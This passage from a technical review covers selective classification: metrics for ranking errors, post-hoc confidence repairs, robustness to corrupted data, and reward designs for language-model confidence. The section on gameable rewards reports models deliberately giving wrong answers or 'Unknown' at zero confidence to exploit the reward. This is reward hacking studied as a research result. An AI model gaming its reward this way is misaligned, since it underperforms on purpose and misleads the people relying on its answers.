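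| Mixup | Worse on CIFAR-10, little change on CIFAR-100 | Controlled training runs |
| CS-KD | Worse, most clearly on CIFAR-10 | Controlled training runs |
| Focal loss | Usually slightly worse | Controlled training runs |
| Longer training | Worse late in training on CIFAR-10 | Changes during training |
| CutMix | Possibly worse | Correlation across seven ViT recipes |
| Adversarial training | Varies by method | Controlled runs without an ordinary baseline |
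| Soft targets with ensembles | Unknown | Calibration results only |
| Distillation | Usually better | Matched pairs of released models |
| Flat-minimum training | Better | Controlled training runs |

The results for Mixup, CS-KD and focal loss all use the MSP. Cattelan and Silva suspected that Mixup causes the kind of underconfidence that logit normalisation repairs, so some of its harm may be reversible after training. Applying logit normalisation to the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Mixup would test this.

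## Where the views part: measures, models and changed data

Researchers disagree about accuracy-driven recipes partly because they use different measures and test different networks. A recipe can score better on a measure that rewards accuracy and worse on one that depends only on the uncertainty ranking. A repair that greatly improves one network's confidence score can do nothing for another's. Results on changed data, such as corrupted photographs or images from a new hospital, also depend on the measure used.

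### AURC, AUROC and coverage at an error limit

Suppose models U and V classify the same 20 inputs. U is 90% accurate, and its two errors rank 8th and 20th in confidence. V is only 70% accurate, but its six errors are its six least confident predictions.

| Coverage | U's selective risk | V's selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 0% |
| 75% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
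| 80% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% |

The two risk-coverage curves cross at 75% coverage. If at most 5% of accepted answers can be wrong, V is the better choice because it can answer 70% of the inputs, while U can answer 35%. If the limit is 10%, U is better because it can answer every input, while V can answer only 75%. AURC, which averages risk over all coverages, is lower, and so better, for U (0.053) than for V (0.058).

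When an application requires a fixed accuracy, Galil and colleagues recommend measuring coverage at that accuracy. If the application has a known range of coverages instead, they suggest averaging selective risk over that range alone. They use AUROC to compare models of different accuracy. Cattelan and Silva object that AUROC and AURC don't always improve together, so tuning a confidence score for AUROC may worsen the risk-coverage curve.

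AURC is hard to interpret alone. A model with 5% errors and a random score has an AURC of 0.05, and so does a model with about 30% errors and a perfect score. Several measures are meant to correct this. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering, so a perfect score always gets 0. Normalised AURC also rescales the result so that a random score always gets 1.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that both corrections keep AURC's main fault, which is the excessive weight it gives to a few very confident errors. They trace the fault to selective risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted answers. At low coverage the denominator is small, so one error has a large effect. They propose the generalised risk, which divides by the number of all inputs:

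$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \ge t\}$$

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. If $a$ is the accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A lower AUGRC is better, and by its formula AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises while the other stays the same. AURC lacks this property. In a list of 10,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

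| Measure | U | V | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.053 | 0.058 | U |
| AUGRC | 0.033 | 0.045 | U |
| Excess AURC | 0.045 | 0 | V |
| Normalised AURC | 0.49 | 0 | V |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 1 | V |
| Coverage with at most 5% errors | 35% | 70% | V |
| Coverage with at most 10% errors | 100% | 75% | U |

In one of Traub and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained with Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better error ranking than one that used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network. The dropout network nevertheless had the better AURC, mainly because a handful of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the predictions may not have been wrong. Traub and colleagues also compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets,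 and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

This is a good reason to prefer AUGRC for general comparisons of methods, but a weaker one for someone with a strict error limit, because a few confident errors can determine how many predictions that person can accept. AUGRC gives those errors less weight than AURC does, so it is an even poorer substitute than AURC for measuring coverage at the limit.

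The choice of measure can also change whether a training recipe appears to help. On the WideResNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, Mixup improved accuracy but worsened AURC. Calculating AUGRC from the network's accuracies and AUROCs gives 0.00354 without Mixup and 0.00347 with it, a very slight improvement. Whether Mixup made the network a worse selective classifier therefore depends on how much weight confident errors should get.

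The case for repairing scores after training depends less on which measure is used. Cattelan and Silva found that, after the repair, a model's accuracy largely determined both its AURC and its coverage at a fixed selective accuracy.

### Lost information or a misread score

Logit normalisation improved most of Cattelan and Silva's models, which suggests that the logits contain ranking information that the MSP does not use. Temperature scaling barely helped Rabanser and Papernot's networks on CIFAR-100, and they report similar results on CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars. Their results suggest that a better ranking requires information from outside the logits.

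| | Cattelan and Silva | Rabanser and Papernot |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 84 released ImageNet models | Three architectures that they trained themselves |
| Training | Many recipes, some with soft targets | Ordinary cross-entropy with random crops and flips |
| Repairs | Temperature scaling, logit margin, logit normalisation and others | Temperature scaling |
| Temperature tuned for | Likelihood or AURC, compared separately | Calibration, following Guo and colleagues, who used likelihood |

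The tuning objective explains part of the difference. Across the 84 models, temperature scaling lowered normalised AURC by an average of 0.037 when tuned for likelihood and 0.058 when tuned for AURC. Even the smaller reduction is more than half of the gain from logit normalisation. If Rabanser and Papernot's networks had been like the models that gained most, their temperature scaling should have produced a visible improvement.

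The networks themselves probably explain more. Torchvision offers MNASNet, a small convolutional network, in four widths, and their normalised AURCs show how uneven the benefit is:

| Width | Accuracy | MSP | Temperature tuned for likelihood | Temperature tuned for AURC | Logit normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 0.224 | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.201 |
| 0.75 | 71.2% | 0.306 | 0.213 | 0.209 | 0.197 |
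| 1.0 | 73.5% | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| 1.3 | 76.5% | 0.327 | 0.210 | 0.199 | 0.183 |

Accuracy rises steadily with width, but the quality of the MSP does not. The networks with widths of 0.75 and 1.3 rank their errors poorly without logit normalisation, whereas the network with a width of 1.0 gains nothing from it. Size is therefore an unlikely cause. A difference in training is more plausible, although Cattelan and Silva do not report the training recipes. Using the MSP for the network with a width of 1.0 and logit normalisation for the others, normalised AURC falls from 0.201 to 0.183 as width increases. Among torchvision's ResNets, logit normalisation did not improve the 18-layer and 34-layer models but greatly improved the 50-layer model.

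Changing the confidence score seems to help less after plain training. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, took four convolutional networks with fixed ImageNet weights and trained a new last layer for each of four datasets. The MSP's average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling, and the logit margin did no better, at 0.874. This agrees with what Rabanser and Papernot found in their own networks.

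Cattelan and Silva found another exception besides the VGG19 they trained on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned EfficientNet-V2-XL with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 epochs on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, and normalisation still brought considerable gains, especially at low selective risk. The cause may be a lasting effect of the network's original training recipe, its architecture or the fine-tuning.

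Rabanser and Papernot also argue on theoretical grounds that temperature scaling can reorder only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because two inputs swap places only at isolated temperatures, where their MSPs are equal. The premise is true, but a swapped pair stays in its new order until the two MSPs are equal again. The amount of reordering therefore depends on how many pairs swap anywhere between a temperature of 1 and the chosen one.

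For some networks, that number is large. Tuning the temperature for AURC raised EfficientNet-V2-XL's AUROC from 0.773 to 0.861, so at least 8.8% of all pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction must have changed order. Tuning it for likelihood instead still raised AUROC to 0.811. VGG16's AUROC stayed at 0.866 with AURC tuning. The claim that temperature scaling has little effect on ranking therefore holds only for some networks.

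Repair leaves the ranking imperfect, with normalised AURC still at about 0.15 or higher even for the best ImageNet models. Some of the remaining error comes from label noise, and some may arise because the logits lack relevant information. On 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 by averaging confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. The same averaging made no difference in another group of 13 networks.

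The two studies are thus largely compatible. In many released models, the logits contain ranking information that the MSP doesn't capture, while in many plainly trained networks the MSP already captures most of it. It is still unknown which parts of a training recipe only make the MSP a poor summary of the logits and which remove useful information from the logits themselves.

A controlled experiment could test whether a training ingredient destroys ranking information or leaves it recoverable from the logits. Researchers would train the same architecture with and without each ingredient, such as Mixup, CutMix, weaker weight decay or longer training, using several random seeds. They would then tune the same repair for AURC on the same held-out images and compare accuracy, AUROC and coverage at a strict error limit before and after the repair. If the repair removed the difference between two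 matched models, the ranking information was still in the logits. If a difference remained, the ingredient had probably destroyed some of that information. Xia and colleagues did much of this for label smoothing and found that normalisation recovered most of the lost performance. No one has done the same for all the ingredients in a modern recipe or for their combinations, which matter because released models rarely use just one.

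### Confidence scores on changed data

Post-hoc methods need labelled data for tuning, and a setting chosen on one kind of data might fail on another. To test this, Cattelan and Silva tuned their methods on 5,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them unchanged to two other datasets, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.

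One of the models was the ResNet-50 with 80.84% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The test measured what share of the new images it could classify while keeping its accepted answers that accurate. The last row of the table gives the limit if the model ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, which is its accuracy on the new data divided by 0.8084.

| | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C, level 2 |
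|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 69.8% | 58.9% |
| Coverage with the MSP | 76.2% | 52.3% |
| Coverage with temperature tuned for AURC | 76.2% | 55.9% |
| Coverage with logit normalisation | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Coverage with a perfect ordering | 86.3% | 72.9% |

Logit normalisation kept its advantage on both datasets, closing about 30% of the gap between the MSP and a perfect ordering on the corrupted images and about 24% on ImageNetV2. But these figures use the highest coverage at which the model could reach the target accuracy. Finding the right threshold requires labelled examples of the new data, because a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs would not guarantee the same accuracy.

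The result was similar for the other models. Those that gained most on ImageNet also gained most on ImageNetV2, and their normalised AURCs on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.98. Every model ranked its errors worse on ImageNetV2, but by about as much as expected from its lower accuracy. Less accurate models also tend to rank their errors worse on ordinary photographs. Six models tested on ImageNet-C followed the same pattern. In this sense, Cattelan and Silva describe selective classification as robust to changed data.

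Rabanser and Papernot are more pessimistic. They tested networks on CIFAR-10C, which applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10 images, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer whose test images come from a different hospital. The gap to a perfect ordering widened as the CIFAR-10C corruptions became more severe, and it also widened on the images from the new hospital. They conclude that abstaining no longer reliably separates easy inputs from hard ones.

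Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. The average gap equals excess AURC, which can grow just because a model makes more errors. If a model's normalised AURC stays at 0.2 while its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, its excess AURC rises from 0.036 to 0.061, even though its ranking is as good as before relative to perfect and random rankings. The wider gap still matters to users, who face more errors among the answers they accept, but it does not mean the ranking has got worse.

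AUROC gives more direct evidence because it measures ranking separately from accuracy. In the 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh tested, the MSP's AUROC was 0.920 on clean images and 0.835 across 19 kinds of corruption. In their networks with retrained last layers, the AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.815 on corruptions they generated. The ranking itself therefore deteriorated, as Rabanser and Papernot suspected, which is still consistent with Cattelan and Silva's finding that the deterioration roughly follows the loss of accuracy.

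Temperature scaling and logit normalisation cannot improve the ranking in the hospital test, because Camelyon17 has only two classes. A better ranking would require a different network or additional information.

Kalita and Singh tested one source of additional information by making six slight changes to each image, such as a 2° rotation or a mild blur. They calculated a consistency score from how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence moved. On clean images, the score was worse than the MSP on average in every group of networks. On images with added noise, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful change because it partly removes noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878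 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

This advantage depended on knowing the kind of corruption in advance. Training a model to combine consistency with confidence raised AUROC by 0.13 when it used labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when it used clean images and 0.002 when it used every family of corruption except noise. For blurred images, training on the other families made the ranking worse by 0.046. Logit normalisation transferred much better from ordinary to corrupted photographs, perhaps because it has only one setting to tune, but Kalita and Singh did not include it in their comparison.

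Deliberate attacks can make the MSP tend to score wrong predictions higher than correct ones. Kalita and Singh mixed clean images with images altered to cause errors, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps. The MSP's AUROC for detecting errors fell to 0.32, well below chance, because the attack made the networks very confident in wrong classes. The consistency score still reached 0.87. An attacker who knew about the consistency score could make attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but this made the attacks less effective. With the strongest setting and a limit of 4 brightness steps, only 6% of them still changed the prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

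## Language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards

With image classifiers, people use accuracy mainly to choose between training recipes. Many language models are trained directly for accuracy in a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers questions, a program checks each final answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The argument that optimizing accuracy does not ensure good error ranking therefore applies more directly to these language models, though there is less evidence on ranking than on calibration.

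A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer, such as "80%". Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, and corresponds to an image classifier's MSP. A model can rank its errors well by one measure and badly by the other.

### What the reward favours

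A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly has an expected reward of 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it writes "I don't know". The reward is the same whether the model states a confidence of 30% or 99%, so training has no direct effect on whether the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being correct.

The reward affects token probabilities because the model samples its answers from them during training. Suppose one answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives them in those proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a model that always gives the first answer earns 0.6. The reward is therefore highest when the likelier answer has a probability of 1, and the same is true for a question whose likelier answer has a 99% chance of being right. A model that maximised the reward perfectly would have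 the same token probability on both questions and could not use it to rank them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Real training doesn't reach this extreme, but Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) note in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that it often concentrates a model's outputs on one dominant answer.

The same incentive exists in benchmarks used to compare finished models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also found that the vast majority of popular language model benchmarks grade this way.

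A later version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, so someone choosing between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

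### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt how much a wrong answer costs. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's chance of being right, $p$, is above the confidence threshold, $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At a threshold of 75%, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

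In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA. They also tried a check where the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention any penalty. The coverage and selective risk were calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within a few points.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Accuracy with check | Coverage with check | Selective risk with check |
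|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 99% | 28% | 61% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 93% | 47% | 42% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 96% | 49% | 36% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 67% | 45% | 34% | 54% | 37% |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also lowered selective risk, which abstaining at random would not do. Agreement between two answers therefore helps rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. This resembles the case for repairing an image classifier's confidence score after training.

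When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Scoring below zero at a threshold of 75%, for example, means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. The models were therefore overconfident, but this does not show that they ranked their errors badly. A model that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would also score below zero if it gave too many of its low-ranked answers.

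The experiment also doesn't show that right-or-wrong rewards caused the overconfidence, because it didn't compare different ways of training the same model. Models released since then may abstain more appropriately.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

The same penalty can serve as a training reward, with a different threshold in each prompt. Wu and colleagues tried this, but their model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO.

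GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. It normally subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and the rest are wrong. At a threshold of 50% the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 90% they are 1 and −9. After both steps, each pair becomes 1 and −1, so the model gets the same training signal at both thresholds. The size of the penalty affects the training signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

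He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, large penalties could dominate training, so the team also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

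The gain in accuracy shows that the model abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong, so it had learned something useful about ranking. But 81% is well below the 90% target in the prompt, so someone who needs a guaranteed error rate would still have to measure the model's actual error rate.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler change, giving the model a fixed reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

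### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to answer every question and state its confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

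$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. That maximum is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be right still increases the reward. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.39 if it states 99%.

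The reward also favours a good ranking, which low calibration error alone does not require. Suppose the chance of being right is 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the rest. A model that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an expected reward of 0.36, while one that states 90% on the first half and 30% on the second has an expected reward of 0.45. As with cross-entropy, though, a real model may fall short of this ideal.

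### Calibration and ranking after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. The first contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions to make some of them much harder. The second set contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

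The table gives results on new questions of the same kinds. The "separate classifier" is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Reward | Confidence score | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
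| Right or wrong | Stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Right or wrong | Token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Right or wrong | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | Stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The calibration reward greatly improved the model's stated confidence and lowered accuracy by less than one point. After ordinary training, stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors. The ordinarily trained model's expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, the same as its error rate, as one would expect if it stated close to 100% confidence on almost every question.

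The original model's stated confidence was already barely better than chance, so this result does not show that the right-or-wrong reward destroyed a good ranking. The model also wasn't trained to state a confidence during ordinary training. Damani and colleagues obtained one during testing by adding a prompt for a number after the model's answer. The effect on calibration depended on the task. On new HotpotQA questions, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became more accurate, but on six unfamiliar datasets it rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

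On HotpotQA, token probability had the highest AUROC of any score in the table, even though its calibration was almost as bad as that of stated confidence. Damani and colleagues say that token probability performs poorly because the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, which raises the probability of the tokens it then writes. That explains the high ECE well, but the remaining differences in probability still ranked the answers fairly well. Someone who set a threshold on held-out HotpotQA questions might therefore do as well with the ordinary model as with the calibration-trained one. On mathematics, however, token probability was almost useless for ranking.

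The calibration reward had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar tasks. On the six other datasets, the model trained with this reward on HotpotQA had an average AUROC of 0.68 using its stated confidence. The ordinary model averaged 0.60 using token probability, 0.58 using the separate classifier and 0.50 using stated confidence. The calibration-trained model's ECE was still 0.21, so its stated confidence was not reliable as a probability.

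For mathematics, Damani and colleagues also tried a short warm-up on 500 written analyses of possible mistakes before the calibration training. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

In later experiments with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, Puri and colleagues also found that the calibration reward did not consistently reduce accuracy. On medical diagnosis, top-1 accuracy was 55% with the calibration reward and 50% with the ordinary one. The corresponding figures were 17% and 19% on HotpotQA, and 27% and 29% on programming.

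### Rewards that a model can game

Small changes to a confidence reward can make wrong answers profitable. If the reward consists only of the squared-error penalty, a model can earn the maximum of 0 on every question by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive, but only if the penalty is not too large. With twice the squared error, the expected reward for an honest attempt is

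$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so the model does better on such questions by answering wrongly on purpose.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They require that honest confidence earns the most and that the expected reward for honesty never falls as $p$ rises. They proved that rewards with these properties can be built by combining the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed:

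$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

A model that states a confidence of $c$ is treated as if it had answered at every threshold $t$ below $c$ and abstained at every higher one. The nonnegative weight $w(t)$ sets how much each threshold counts. Choosing $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives the RLCR reward, which is $f(c) = 2c - c^2$ for a correct answer and $g(c) = -c^2$ for a wrong one. A model trained with RLCR therefore learns to make good decisions at all thresholds at once, with more weight on the lower ones.

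Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards. The table gives its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed from each question, which makes a question harder if those paragraphs are needed to answer it.

| Reward | Can be gamed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus squared error | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
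| Right or wrong, minus twice the squared error | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, plus a logarithmic score | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty removed about 16% of the right answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because the model gains from giving up only when its chance of success is low. The logarithmic score makes giving up worthwhile when that chance is below about 65%, and it reduced accuracy more. By the end of training with rewards it could game, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

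Writing "Unknown" is also the right response when a wrong answer would be much worse than no answer. But the designer of the reward has fixed the confidence threshold for answering, perhaps without meaning to, so a user who would accept a 40% chance of being right can no longer get an answer.

The theory did not predict every result. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the squared error barely reduced accuracy. On another set, a reward that meets all the conditions reduced accuracy on the easiest problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. A proof that a reward can't be gamed describes what the model has an incentive to do, but training can fail to produce that behavior.

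### Label smoothing in language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests using examples of good responses. It uses cross-entropy on each token instead of a right-or-wrong reward, so developers can add label smoothing as they do for image classifiers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that instruction tuning made models overconfident and that label smoothing reduced this overconfidence.

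They compared training with and without a smoothing level of 0.1, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The figures below are for MMLU, after tuning on the Tulu3Mixture dataset.

| Model | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
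| Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Results were similar on two other benchmarks and with two other tuning datasets. Smoothing helped less in the smaller Llama 3 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' large vocabularies and small internal representations, which limit how overconfident they can become.

The main results include accuracy, ECE and a second calibration measure that gives more weight to large deviations, but not AUROC or AURC, so they do not show whether smoothing harms error ranking in language models. In image classifiers, smoothing often improved calibration and weakened ranking in the same network, so better calibration does not rule out worse ranking.

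Other work shows that token probability can rank uncertainty poorly in instruction-tuned models. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, tested nine such models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets. They compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the answer letters with a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the MSP and how the model's activations change from layer to layer.

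The classifier had a lower AURC than the MSP in 41 of 45 comparisons. On MMLU, it reduced AURC from 0.505 to 0.287 for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 0.111 to 0.109 for Qwen2.5-14B. Each model's answers were the same under both scores, so these differences come entirely from ranking. As with image classifiers, the MSP omits much information in some models and very little in others.

Eusebi and colleagues used models that other groups had already trained, so their results can't show which part of the training caused the difference. Measuring AURC on Huang and colleagues' matched models would test the effect of label smoothing directly, without any new training.

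## Choosing a training pipeline

The best way to compare training recipes depends on what people will do with the predictions. Top-1 accuracy may be the right target if every input must get an answer, nobody acts on the confidence score, and all errors are about equally serious. An app that sorts holiday photographs into albums is a typical case. If a person or a slower system can take over doubtful cases, it is useful to compare recipes at the coverage or error rate the application needs.

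Calibration matters too when the probabilities are used to calculate costs. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) gives the example of fraud detection, where missing a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment. Suppose an investigation costs 5 and always shows whether the payment is fraudulent. It is then worth investigating a payment of 1,000 if the chance of fraud is above 0.5%, but a payment of 20 only if the chance is above 25%. A score that ranks payments well but is not a probability isn't enough to make both decisions.

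### The cost of errors and referrals

If an error costs $c_e$ and a referral costs $c_r$, the expected cost per case at a given threshold is

$$C = \phi R\,c_e + (1-\phi)\,c_r$$

where $\phi$ is coverage and $R$ is selective risk. The formula assumes that whoever handles the referred cases makes no errors.

In the following invented example, an error costs 100 and a referral costs 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
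|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 83% |
| Cost per case without abstention | 15 | 17 |
| Coverage with abstention | 40% | 60% |
| Selective risk with abstention | 4% | 2% |
| Cost of accepted errors | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Cost of referrals | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Total cost per case with abstention | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Model A costs less than model B if the model must answer every case, but more if it can abstain. Using no model and referring every case would cost 5 per case, so A saves only 0.4 per case, while B saves 1.8.

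By Chow's rule, a case is worth accepting only if its chance of error is below $c_r/c_e$, here 5%. This limit applies to each case, not to the average over accepted cases. If B's user lowers the threshold to accept another 10% of cases, and a tenth of those answers are wrong, selective risk rises only to 3.1%, but the cost per case rises from 3.2 to 3.7. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the user can set the threshold at 0.95. Otherwise, the user can calculate the cost at each threshold on held-out data and choose the one with the lowest cost.

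The formula's assumptions are easy to relax. If the reviewer gets 2% of referred cases wrong, each referral effectively costs 7, and the totals become 5.8 for A and 4.0 for B. If staff can check only 40% of cases, coverage must be at least 60%, which rules out A's threshold. If an error costs 10 instead of 100, only cases the model is more likely to get wrong than right are worth referring, so accuracy matters much more.

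Assigning the same cost to every error is a simplification. Kang and Mussmann compared classifiers of toxic comments, making an error more costly the more the human annotators had agreed about the comment. A fine-tuned language model was wrong on 4.7% of comments and a simple word-count model on 5.3%. Weighted by cost, both had an error of 1.8%, because most mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators. A confidence threshold may well refer many of these ambiguous cases, and the remaining errors would then cost more than the average error, so it is safer to estimate $c_e$ from errors the system would accept. Kang and Mussmann also used the costs in training, but the benefits were inconsistent, so costs seem more useful for comparing models than for training them.

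### The order of steps

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least.

1. Read the recipe for soft targets. Look for label smoothing, Mixup, CutMix and distillation in the training code and its default settings, because papers sometimes leave them out. Check which weights the recipe produced, since one architecture may come in several versions. Finding a soft target is a reason to test the model, not to reject it.
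2. Plot the risk-coverage curve on labelled data that played no part in training, and mark the intended operating point. Risk should fall as coverage falls, but Cattelan and Silva found that EfficientNet-V2-XL's risk rises again at low coverage.
3. Try a post-hoc repair on held-out data. Start with the logit margin, then try logit normalisation, and keep the MSP if neither helps. Cattelan and Silva recommend tuning for the same measure that the user wants to improve, and comparing models only after the repair.
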